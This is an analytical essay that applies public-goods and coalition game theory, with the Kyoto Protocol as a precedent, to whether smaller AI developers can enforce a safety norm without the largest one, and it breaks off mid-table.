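# Whether a small group of AI developers can exert collective leverage without a large pivotal member

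## The question and the game theory it needs

Companies that develop the most advanced AI systems share some of the risks those systems create. An accident at one company can harm people who never dealt with it, make competitors lose their customers' trust, or lead to regulation of all of them. Developers can reduce such risks without waiting for a law by adopting a safety norm, a rule of conduct that lowers shared risk but burdens each developer that follows it. A norm might require longer testing before release or a slower pace in training new models. But developers are few and unequal in size, and much of the risk remains if the largest one ignores the norm.

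Suppose several developers want a norm and the largest declines. What can the others make it do? The developers that agree to follow the norm form a coalition, and the one that stays out is the outsider. The coalition has leverage if it can change what the outsider does by making the outsider's payoff depend on the coalition's choice. An obvious way to try this is to refuse to follow the norm unless the outsider does too.

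Whether that works depends on four questions that are easy to confuse. Is the large developer a veto player, meaning that no coalition suffices without it? Would the others benefit from the norm without it? Would they really drop the norm if it refused, which is what makes a threat credible? And would it mind if they did? A coalition that benefits from the norm without the large developer may, for that reason, struggle to convince anyone that it would drop the norm.

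The question became pressing in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) listed among the signatories Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, though a chief scientist's signature does not commit the company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories acknowledged that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The term "prisoner's dilemma" has an exact meaning in game theory, and a coalition's prospects depend a good deal on whether it applies here.

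### Public goods and free riding

A public good is a benefit that its providers cannot keep from anyone in the group. Lower risk is a public good among AI developers. If four of five developers hold back and this makes a disaster less likely, the fifth is safer too. The fifth can therefore free ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without holding back itself.

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of groups on this point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) and restated it in his dictionary article *collective action* (2008). He argued that a common interest alone gives no one a reason to act on it, whereas economists before him had often assumed that people who shared an interest would act on it. A farmer gets the higher price that a tariff brings whether or not he paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it, and his dues alone are unlikely to have decided whether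 the tariff passed.

Two of Olson's claims are relevant to AI developers. The first is that small groups organise more easily than large ones. If two equal firms stand to gain from a subsidy, each collects half the benefit of any lobbying it does. With ten firms the share falls to a tenth, and with a million to a millionth. Two firms also have reason to strike a deal, because each one's conduct visibly changes the other's profits. In a very large group, nobody notices a defector and there is no one to bargain with. Olson's claim holds only if other things are equal, because a larger group may also contain more members with the money and motive to contribute.

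Olson's other claim is that small members tend to exploit large ones. The member that wants the good most provides as much of it as it wants for itself. The others get that amount free and have little or no reason to add to it. Olson saw this pattern in military alliances, international organisations and cartels.

Five AI developers make a small group by this standard, so the theory allows for a bargain. In the claim about exploitation, Olson's "great" member is the one with the strongest demand for the good. A developer can do the largest share of frontier AI work and still want a safety norm no more than its small rivals do. In that case, Olson's argument doesn't imply that it will carry the burden, so the claim is consistent with the largest developer declining to contribute, as it does here.

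### Two games that look alike

Game theorists describe a situation like this with a payoff table. Each cell in the tables below gives two payoffs, first for the developer choosing the row and then for the developer choosing the column.

The prisoner's dilemma:

| | Other follows the norm | Other ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the norm** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ignore it** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each developer gets a higher payoff by ignoring the norm, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other follows the norm, and 2 instead of 0 if the other ignores it. Ignoring the norm is therefore a dominant strategy for both, and they end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both following it.

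The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

| | Other follows the norm | Other ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Follow the norm** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Ignore it** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change in payoffs is that a developer that ignores the norm while the other follows it now gets 2 instead of 4. With that change, each developer's best reply is to do what the other does, whether that is following the norm or ignoring it. The game therefore has two equilibria, outcomes from which neither developer gains by changing its choice alone. Both developers prefer the same equilibrium, but doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it.

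Axios describes a world that is safer if everyone slows down together, but where anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Both tables fit that description, and holding back alone yields 0 in each. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure that all the others were holding back, which the description leaves out. If it would race ahead, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone will not help. If it would hold back too, they mainly need reassurance that the others will do the same.

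Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing from OpenAI, gave an early account of AI safety in these terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that markets, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to make products safe, but that these reasons are weaker for AI than for established industries. Competition weakens safety further, because when one company reduces its safety work to move faster, its rivals expect to fall behind in the race and reduce theirs to keep up. Askell and colleagues called this a collective action problem, since all the companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would do better by defecting. The argument assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they acknowledged may not exist.

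They also argued that a developer should follow the norm if its expected payoff from doing so exceeds its expected payoff from ignoring it. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other developer following the norm. In both tables, the expected payoff from following the norm is 3*p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected payoff from ignoring it is 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2, so *p* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. In the stag hunt, ignoring the norm always pays 2, so a developer should follow it if *p* exceeds two-thirds. From the same condition they drew five factors that favour cooperation: trust, which raises *p*; a high payoff when both cooperate; a small loss for cooperating alone; a small gain from exploiting a cooperator; and a bad result when both defect. They added that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the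 reverse.

The analysis is simple, as its creators said. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, deliberate, and visible to the other player. It has only two players, so it includes no coalition and no large outsider.

### Which game developers are in

No one can observe AI developers' payoffs directly, and researchers who assign numbers to them get different games. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write mainly about states racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the most competent people in every field of thought. The first table above uses their numbers for the view they oppose. They argue that a lead is worth less than its champions suppose, because rivals can steal models or sabotage the leader, and that racing brings more danger. They therefore cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and the payoff when both race from 2 to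 1. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. With the new numbers, racing is still weakly dominant, because a racer does as well as a non-racer against a restrained opponent (3 each) and better against another racer (1 against 0). The table would become a stag hunt if the payoff for racing alone fell slightly further.

At the other extreme, the parties may have no common interest in restraint. In the experimental game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each in a round when both choose the unsafe action and 1 each when both play safe. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock. Over the whole race, however, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always play safe expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance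 of avoiding that loss. Once the chance of loss passes about 13 percent, safe play is the better joint policy and the players face a dilemma. So a developer that refuses a norm may be free riding, or it may believe the risk is too low to justify restraint. In the second case, reassurance about the others' conduct would not change its decision.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in a game whose structure depends on the level of danger. The firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, and each earns more the more capable its own system is and the less capable its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more capable system gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the game is again Deadlock. Joint racing is more profitable than joint pacing (keeping level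 with safety knowledge), and no equilibrium of the main type they study keeps two tied firms at the safe pace permanently. In a middle range of danger, joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria and both firms prefer pacing, much as in a stag hunt. When the danger is high, joint racing is no longer an equilibrium.

The middle range shows why a shared preference can fail to produce restraint. In one of their examples, a firm slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing down while the rival keeps racing. Slowing yields 0.3396 per unit of the firm's initial profit and racing yields 0.3448, so the firm races, even though the difference is only about 1.5 percent.

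Fudenberg and Koh also examine firms whose internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. In the middle range, when the danger cannot exceed a certain level, pacing survives only if the delay is short. With a longer delay, each firm would break away before the other could respond, even though both prefer pacing, which returns them to something like a prisoner's dilemma. Which game developers play therefore depends partly on how much they can see of each other's progress. This model also has only two firms, and the only harm it counts from a disaster is their lost profits.

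Katja Grace (2026) made the hopeful case in *An easy coordination problem?*, published in April on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. She pointed out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all call AI a huge and imminent risk while they race to build it. She asked whether a pause would really not happen if these four talked and decided they wanted one, given that they are rich, clever and used to getting difficult things done. She granted that China's leader is also necessary, and wondered what stops anyone from approaching him.

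Grace's argument is a good one if the situation is a stag hunt. Only a few people are involved, they can talk to each other, and they say they fear the same outcome. Fudenberg and Koh note that by September Amodei had called for pacing the frontier and the other three had voiced support. But Grace assumes that everyone who is needed already wants the pause, or that the others can persuade anyone who doesn't. Her argument doesn't cover what the rest should do if one of them remains unwilling. A chief executive's power may also depend on investors who expect progress, in which case a personal wish to slow down matters less than it seems to.

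### Outside options and two kinds of threat

When one party is unwilling, the rest have to bargain with it, and the terms depend on what each side gets if the talks fail, which economists call its outside option. Suppose two partners can earn 10 together and nothing apart. If they split the gain from cooperating equally, each gets 5. If one of them could earn 6 alone, it would accept no less than that. Cooperation would then add only 4, and splitting that gain equally would leave this partner with 8 and the other with 2. Its share rises because it needs the joint venture less, even though it contributes no more than before. A party can therefore gain bargaining power by improving its own outside option or by worsening the other side's.

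In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm tied with its rival at the safety level can guarantee itself at least the payoff from joint racing by racing forever, whatever the rival does. It will therefore reject any agreement that offers less.

The value of the largest developer's outside option, which is to refuse the norm, depends on what the others in the group do. If they follow the norm without it, it stays free to develop as it likes and benefits from the lower risk while they accept the limits. If they abandon the norm, it keeps its freedom but loses the lower risk. This is why the others seem to have leverage when they withhold their own compliance.

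A coalition that tells an outsider "We will not follow the norm unless you do" is threatening to withhold participation. Carrying out the threat removes a public good, which harms the outsider, the coalition's own members and everyone else who would have been safer. The members do avoid the burden of following the norm.

"We will deny you something you need" works differently, because it threatens to withhold a good, such as the results of joint safety research or access to a service that the coalition runs. The coalition must be able to give the good to some developers and keep it from others. The loss can then fall on the refuser alone, while the norm goes ahead. Olson called such rewards and punishments selective incentives, and he found them in nearly every large group that had stayed organised for long. Unions make membership a condition of employment; professional associations offer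 their members referrals, insurance and publications. He also observed that established and well-placed groups obtain selective incentives more easily than newcomers. Small developers who face a much larger one may have little that it needs.

A coalition can have one of these levers without the other, so a boycott's success, for instance, is weak evidence about whether refusing to follow a norm would work.

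### Five developers

A numerical example makes it possible to keep track of all this. Five developers carry out all frontier AI development:

| Developer | Share of frontier development |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| B | 20% |
| C | 20% |
| D | 10% |
| E | 10% |

Each percentage point of development that follows the norm gives every developer, member or not, a benefit of 0.25. Each coalition member bears the same fixed cost, *c*. If the members together hold *S* percentage points, a member's payoff is 0.25*S* − *c* and an outsider's is 0.25*S*. With no norm, everyone gets 0.

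These rules leave out a great deal. They equate a developer's share of the work with its share of the risk, although a reckless developer with 10 percent could be more dangerous than a careful one with 40. Benefits rise linearly, so there is no critical mass below which the norm is useless. All five developers value safety equally, so none is Olson's member with unusually strong demand. The norm burdens A no more than E, although in a real slowdown the leader might lose its lead. Outsiders do not speed up when others slow down, so there is no leakage, in which extra activity elsewhere undoes one group's restraint. Each developer either follows the norm fully or ignores it, and all of them know the numbers and can see who follows it. No developer pays another to join, each cares only about its own payoff, and no government or sixth developer interferes.

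Under these assumptions, A differs from the others only in how much it adds to *S* when it follows the norm. A adds 40 points, B and C add 20 each, and D and E add 10 each. Any special bargaining power A has in the example must come from that difference.

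## When one large developer is indispensable

A's 40 points matter most if a norm is useless below some critical mass. The example has had no such threshold so far, so suppose now that the norm achieves nothing until the developers following it together hold a certain number of points, the quota. A coalition suffices if its members' combined points reach the quota.

### Pivotal members and veto players

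A developer is pivotal to a coalition that reaches the quota with it but not without it. Whether it is pivotal therefore depends on who else has joined. At a quota of 51, A is pivotal to B and D because it raises their total from 30 to 70. It isn't pivotal to B, C, D and E, who already have 60.

To find out whether A is a veto player, one that no coalition can do without, it is enough to look at the coalition of everybody else. If all the others together fall short, any smaller group of them falls short too, so A is a veto player. If all the others together reach the quota, they suffice without A, so it isn't. A member is therefore a veto player if and only if the quota exceeds what all the others hold together:

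*q* > *W* − *w*

Here *q* is the quota, *W* is the total held by all members, and *w* is the member's own share. With a total of 100, A is a veto player at any quota above 60. B and C become veto players above 80, and D and E above 90. The four smaller developers together hold 60 points, so without A they can meet a quota of 51 with 9 points to spare, but they fall one point short of a quota of 61.

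So a large share doesn't by itself make a developer indispensable. A has 40 percent of the work but is dispensable at a quota of 51. At a quota of 95, E is as indispensable as A with only 10 percent.

### How often each developer is pivotal

The veto test gives only a yes or no answer. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a finer measure in 1954. It is based on the orders in which the developers could join one at a time. In each order, the pivotal developer is the one whose points first bring the total up to the quota. A developer's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

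Five developers can join in 120 different orders. At a quota of 51, A is pivotal if the developers ahead of it hold between 11 and 50 points. This never happens when A joins first or last. When A joins second, it happens in the 12 orders where B or C joins first. When A joins third or fourth, it happens in all 24 orders for each position. A is therefore pivotal in 60 of the 120 orders, so its index is 1/2.

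When the threshold is 61, A is pivotal if the developers that join before it hold between 21 and 60 points. A can no longer be pivotal when it joins second, because no other developer has more than 20 points. When A joins third, it is pivotal in 20 of the 24 orders, all except those where D and E join first. It is always pivotal when it joins fourth, and now also when it joins last. A is therefore pivotal in 68 of the 120 orders, or 17/30. The same method gives the other developers' figures.

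| Quota | A | B and C, each | D and E, each | Veto players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 | none |
| 61 | 17/30 | 3/20 | 1/15 | A |
| 81 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 1/20 | A, B, C |
| 91 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | all five |

A's index rises only from 0.50 to about 0.57 when the quota goes from 51, where the others can do without A, to 61, where they can't. It falls at higher quotas because a norm that needs nearly everyone also gives the smaller developers a veto. At 81, B's index equals A's, although B's share is half as large.

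A rival measure, named after John Banzhaf, shows A's power falling instead as it gains a veto. It counts coalitions rather than orders. A developer's score is the number of coalitions in which it is pivotal, divided by the sum of those numbers for all developers. A's score is 12 out of 24, or 50 percent, at a quota of 51, and 10 out of 22, or 45 percent, at a quota of 61, where it has a veto. Both indices average over many coalitions, most of which may never form, so neither can replace the simple test of whether the others can reach the quota without A.

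### What a veto player can claim

Suppose a sufficient coalition produces a gain of 1, which its members can divide as they like, and any other coalition produces nothing. A division of the gain is in the core if no group could do better by breaking away.

If the quota is 61 and a division gives A 0.9 and B 0.1, then A, C and D, who hold 70 points, could form a coalition without B and share B's 0.1. The same objection applies to any division that gives something to a developer other than A, because the others can always reach the quota without that developer. They cannot reach it without A, so the only division in the core gives A the whole gain.

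If there are several veto players, they can split the gain among themselves in any proportion, and the others still get nothing. If there are none, the core is empty, because whatever the split, some group can do better by agreeing on another. At 51, for instance, B, C, D and E might agree on a quarter each. A can then offer D and E 0.3 each and keep 0.4. B, now left with nothing, can offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4.

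The result at 61 is bad for the smaller developers, but it depends on them competing with each other to join A. If B, C, D and E bargain as a single party with 60 points, that party and A are both veto players, and any split between them is in the core. At 51 the change is greater, because the four have enough points without A, and A adds nothing. At 61, A could try to break up the bloc by making a separate offer to B, C and D, so the bloc's strength depends on whether its members would reject such an offer.

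A safety norm also differs from this voting game because outsiders can free ride on it. In the game, anyone outside the successful coalition gets nothing, so everyone wants to be inside. The game also assumes that members can divide the gain among themselves, but the example of the five developers rules out payments. A's "whole gain" would have to take some other form, such as exemptions from the norm's most expensive rules. Finally, the indices measure only how much the others need A, so they treat an A that badly wants the norm the same as an A that thinks it pointless.

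### How restraint adds up

A quota of 51 or 61 assumes that one developer's restraint can substitute for another's, point for point. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out that economists had traditionally made this assumption about public goods, but that others are possible. The amount available to everyone may be the sum of what individuals provide, the smallest amount anyone provides, which he called the weakest-link rule, or the largest, which he called the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, he noted, each individual has a veto over the total.

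AI safety plausibly includes all three. If the danger is that the whole industry moves faster than governments can respond, each developer's slowdown adds to the total, and A's adds the most. If the danger is that someone lets out a system that can copy itself across the internet, the risk depends largely on the least careful developer. If the problem is finding a reliable way to control advanced systems, one developer's success is enough, provided it publishes the method.

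When the outcome depends on total restraint, A is indispensable only if the quota is above 60. Under the weakest-link rule, A is always indispensable, but so are D and E. Under the best-shot rule, no developer is indispensable unless only A can afford the research.

If any one developer can cause a catastrophe, every developer capable of doing so is a veto player, whatever its size. How far this holds depends on how likely a careless developer is to cause one. Suppose that a developer ignoring the norm has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, that a developer following it has a 0.5 percent chance, and that these chances are independent. If all five ignore the norm, the risk for the year is 22.6 percent. If four follow it, the risk is 6.9 percent, and if all five do, 2.5 percent. Four developers can therefore remove most of the danger without the fifth, whether the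 fifth is A or E. With chances this small, the total risk is close to the sum of the individual risks, so this case is closer to the rule of totals than to the weakest link.

If one careless developer has a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk stays at about 90 percent however careful the other four are, and the weakest-link rule describes the situation well. Many real goods lie between the extremes. Cornes (2007) analysed such cases in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calling them "weaker link" and "better shot".

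Whether a developer is indispensable also depends on the risk limit. In the 5 percent case, a limit of 7 percent on the yearly risk leaves no developer indispensable, since any four can meet it, while a limit of 5 percent makes all five indispensable. People who agree about how dangerous each developer is may therefore disagree about whether a norm can work without the largest one, only because they would accept different amounts of risk.

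An indispensable developer may also be less tempted to free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer that ignores the norm removes the protection for everyone, including itself, so it can't benefit from the others' restraint. In the laboratory experiments reported in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), people free rode least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule, as predicted. This is encouraging for a group that faces a large developer with a veto, as long as that developer wants the lower risk. A developer that believes the risk is already small has no reason to follow the norm, and it still has its veto.

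### Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The best-documented real case of a quota and a large party that refused is the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, a climate treaty in which industrialised countries undertook to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Article 25, reproduced in the United Nations' treaty records, set two conditions for the protocol to enter into force. At least 55 parties had to ratify it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Such a rule is called a minimum participation clause.

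The Sun Journal (2004) reported shares of 36 percent for the United States and 17 percent for Russia. At the start, neither country had a veto, because the remaining countries held 64 percent without the United States and 83 percent without Russia.

Then President George W. Bush withdrew US support in 2001. The remaining countries could now reach at most 64 percent of 1990 emissions, or 47 percent without Russia. Russia's share had not changed, but it now had an effective veto. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* described its ratification as vital for that reason. Even in December 2007, after later ratifications, the countries supporting the protocol accounted for only 61.6 percent of 1990 emissions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*. Without Russia's 17 percent, they would have been more than 10 points short of the threshold.

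So the largest emitter was dispensable, but its departure made a smaller one indispensable. In the veto rule, *W* has to be the total held by the parties still willing to join, which falls with each refusal. The same thing happens to the five developers at a quota of 51. If A refuses, the other four have 60 points, and losing even D or E, with 10 each, would leave 50, which is not enough. All four therefore become veto players, and any of them could hold out for better terms.

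Russia got some things it wanted before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol in November 2004. According to the encyclopedia entry, the parties agreed at Bonn in July 2001 to let countries sell spare emission rights to each other and count a limited amount of carbon absorbed by forests towards their targets. Both changes suited Russia, which had enormous forests and whose emissions had dropped after the Soviet economy collapsed. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said at the time that Russia would speed up ratification.

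The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Russia received concessions in return for its signature. Other countries also wanted emissions trading and credit for forests, and the EU had commercial reasons for a trade agreement. Russia also got far less than the whole gain, which a sole veto player would receive in the core. One likely reason is that Russia would have lost from its own veto, because it could sell its spare emission rights only if the protocol entered into force.

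The Kyoto Protocol is a clear test of whether a coalition can meet its quota without its largest potential member, because the treaty stated the quota as a number. That number, 55 percent, did not correspond to any physical threshold in the atmosphere. The protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, but the largest emitter among the industrialised countries remained outside, and large developing countries such as China and India were parties without targets. A coalition of AI developers could likewise meet a quota written into its own agreement and still be too small to make anyone much safer.

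### Which developer is the large one

In the example, A has twice the share of its nearest rival. No AI company had a lead like that in late 2026, and which company ranked first depended on the measure.

One measure is compute, the processing power that developers use to build and run their systems. The research institute Epoch AI estimates it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table applies the veto rule to figures for five US developers from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI.

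| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Veto player at a quota above |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28% | 72% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19% | 81% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16% | 84% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10% | 90% |

By this measure, no developer has a veto at a quota of 61. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be from about 1.0 to 2.5 million. The top of that range would put it well ahead of OpenAI, but the other four, at their central estimates, would still meet the quota with 64 percent.

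If OpenAI refused to join a norm with a quota of 51 percent, DeepMind would become indispensable, as Russia did to Kyoto after the United States refused. The other four developers would have 72 percent between them. They could still meet the quota without Anthropic, though only just, but losing DeepMind would leave them with 46 percent.

The ranking changes when developers are compared by the chips they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Much of that capacity goes to outside customers or other parts of Google, so DeepMind can't use all of it for training.

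Anthropic is the largest developer by revenue. Its run-rate revenue, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to a filing with the US securities regulator cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reported that OpenAI's was about $50 billion in September. Investors had previously estimated $70 billion by applying Anthropic's way of counting revenue to OpenAI. The two companies' figures are still not strictly comparable, but Anthropic's is higher than either number for OpenAI. Anthropic took the lead only recently. In 2025, OpenAI earned nearly three dollars for every dollar that Anthropic did, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). The comparison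 hardly works for Google and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising.

Counting users instead of revenue reverses the result. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and Google's Gemini and Meta AI had about a billion each, with Anthropic's Claude probably far behind. Anthropic can lead in revenue with so few users because businesses pay it heavily for work such as programming.

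OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly tied on capability. In late November, the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that their best public models both scored about 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Small differences on such tests depend on how the testers build them. In early September, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Days later it replaced part of its test set, and the two models tied at 53. Leads are also short. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead lasted little more than three months. These rankings cover only released models, but a model can be dangerous before its developer releases it, and Parekh notes that OpenAI has an unreleased model better than anything it sells.

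Which measure matters depends on what the norm restrains. For a limit on training, the relevant measure is compute used for research and training, which was about half of OpenAI's total compute in 2025. For a norm on product deployment, the number of users is more relevant. Revenue is a poor measure of how much risk a developer creates, but it helps determine how long the developer could afford to hold out in a dispute.

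All these comparisons leave out developers other than the five. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimated that the five together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a norm that needed to cover 51 percent of it could fall short even if all five signed. The explorer also leaves out Chinese developers, some of which Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) described as globally competitive in capability. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines, scored 42 on the Artificial Analysis test where the two American leaders scored 53. If any developer above some level of capability could cause a catastrophe, the number of veto players depends on whether that level is nearer to 42 or 53 on that test.

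## The smallest group for which a safety norm pays

A quota can come from the text of a treaty, the nature of a danger, or the burden of restraint. If only a few developers follow a safety norm, each carries the full burden and gets little extra safety, so following the norm benefits them only if enough others do too.

### Schelling's *k*

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, worked out how large a group must be for its members to benefit from following a norm that others ignore. He began with ice hockey players who went without helmets even after a stick injured the brain of Boston's Teddy Green. One player told Newsweek that going without a helmet was foolish, but he did it because the others did. He said that if the league made helmets compulsory, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind.

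Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to yes-or-no choices like this one, with any number of people. In his version, everyone has the same payoffs. Ignoring the rule is still the dominant strategy, and each person is better off the more of the others follow it. The smallest group whose members are better off following the rule than if nobody did has *k* people, where *k* is greater than one.

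A coalition is viable if it has at least *k* members. Outsiders gain even more than members, who may well resent them, but the members still prefer the rule to having none. In a two-player dilemma, *k* can only be two, so either player can prevent the deal by refusing. With more players, a coalition may benefit its members even if some players stay out.

For equal developers, *k* depends on the cost *c* and on *b*, the benefit that every developer gets when one more developer follows the norm. If *m* developers follow the norm, each of them gets *bm* − *c*, which is at least zero when *m* is at least *c*/*b*. So *k* is *c*/*b*, rounded up. (If *c*/*b* is a whole number, *k* members only break even, and they need one more to gain.)

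Suppose the five developers were equal, with 20 points each. At a benefit of 0.25 per point, each additional follower is worth 5 to every developer. If following the norm costs 14, *c*/*b* is 2.8 and *k* is 3. Two followers would lose 4 each, while three would gain 1 each.

Schelling also asked how *k* changes when more outsiders appear. If some shipowners pay for a lighthouse, its light is worth as much to them however many other ships use it, so *k* stays the same. If some whalers limit their catch while many others don't, the whales may disappear anyway, and then no group of whalers gains from its restraint, whatever its size. The five-developer example works like the lighthouse, because a sixth developer that ignored the norm would not reduce the benefit of the others' restraint. Real AI development would be closer to whaling if newcomers did the work that members gave up.

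### Who carries the cost

The five actual developers hold different numbers of points, so a coalition's viability depends on its total points, and no single head count can serve as *k*. At a cost of 14, a coalition needs 14 ÷ 0.25 = 56 points to break even. Fourteen coalitions hold at least that many, but only four of them would fall below 56 if any one member left. The table shows these four and the coalition of all five developers.

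| Coalition | Points | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total cost to members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60 | 1 | 15 | 28 |
| A, C | 60 | 1 | 15 | 28 |
| A, D, E | 60 | 1 | 15 | 42 |
| B, C, D, E | 60 | 1 | 15 | 56 |
| All five | 100 | 11 | – | 70 |

The first four coalitions each have 60 points, so they produce the same amount of safety. They differ only in which developers supply it and how much those developers give up in total. BCDE's members give up the most, because it takes four developers to supply what A and B could supply between them.

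The coalition of B, C, D and E is also the best one for A. If those four follow the norm without A, they gain 1 each and A gains 15. If A joined them, everyone would gain 11, which is 10 more for each of the four but 4 less for A.

D and E could fairly object that each of them gives up 14 to supply 10 points, when A could supply 40 by giving up the same amount. A could answer that the four gain without its help, and that if it teamed up with B instead, the other three would benefit without contributing. Neither argument settles who should join. All five developers prefer any of these coalitions to no norm, but each would rather stay out of whichever one forms.

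This is a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both crash if neither does. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, pointed out that countries facing a prisoner's dilemma over whether to restrain themselves can end up in a game of chicken over whether to sign a treaty. He found that if identical countries decide one after another, the early ones stay out, and the last ones join because the treaty would otherwise fail.

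The same holds for the five developers. If A can refuse first, and irrevocably, the other four must choose between gaining 1 each and gaining nothing. But D could also refuse first. The only viable groups with no spare members would then be AB and AC, and D gets 15 whichever one forms. So the advantage goes to whoever refuses first, which need not be the largest developer. If A and any other developer both refuse, no viable group remains and everyone gets 0.

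A's role also depends on the norm's cost per member. If the cost is above 15, a coalition needs more than 60 points, so none is viable without A. If it is below 10, A would gain from following the norm even if nobody else did, because its own 40 points are worth 10 to it. With A's size unchanged, a coalition can therefore be viable without A at a cost of 14 but not at 16.

### Stable coalitions

A viable coalition may still fall apart if one of its members would do better by leaving. To study this in price cartels, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, defined two conditions. A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving it, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining it. For equal parties, let *M*(*m*) be what each member gets in a coalition of *m*, and *O*(*m*) what each outsider gets:

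- Internal stability: *O*(*m* − 1) ≤ *M*(*m*)
- External stability: *M*(*m* + 1) ≤ *O*(*m*)

Both comparisons account for how the move changes the coalition's size. Outsiders may earn more than members, but a member that leaves won't necessarily earn what outsiders earn now, because its departure shrinks the coalition.

If D left BCDE, the other three would hold 50 points, worth 12.5 to each, against a cost of 14. They would drop the norm and D would get 0 instead of 1, so D stays. A gets 15 outside and would get only 11 inside, so A stays out. BCDE is therefore stable, and so are AB, AC and ADE, for the same reasons.

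The coalition of all five is not stable. If B left, the rest would still hold 80 points and gain 6 each, so they would keep following the norm, and B's payoff would rise from 11 to 20. Each of the other nine larger coalitions also has at least one member that could leave without ending the norm and would gain by leaving. So the only stable coalitions that follow the norm are the four that gain least from it.

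### Why treaties stay small or shallow

In the early 1990s, economists began applying these conditions to environmental treaties. No court can force a country to join a treaty or remain in it, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer to stay. Economists call such treaties self-enforcing. *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2006) notes that the term is a little misleading, because it refers to stable membership and not to whether members keep their promises.

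*Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) showed that viable and stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used two different models and found that treaties could achieve little in either.

In a report for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, Barrett worked through an example in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Each unit cut gives all ten a benefit of 10, but cutting gets more expensive as a country does more of it. A country acting alone cuts 40 units. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the members together, so each cuts 80 units if there are two members, 120 if there are three, and so on.

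| Treaty members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
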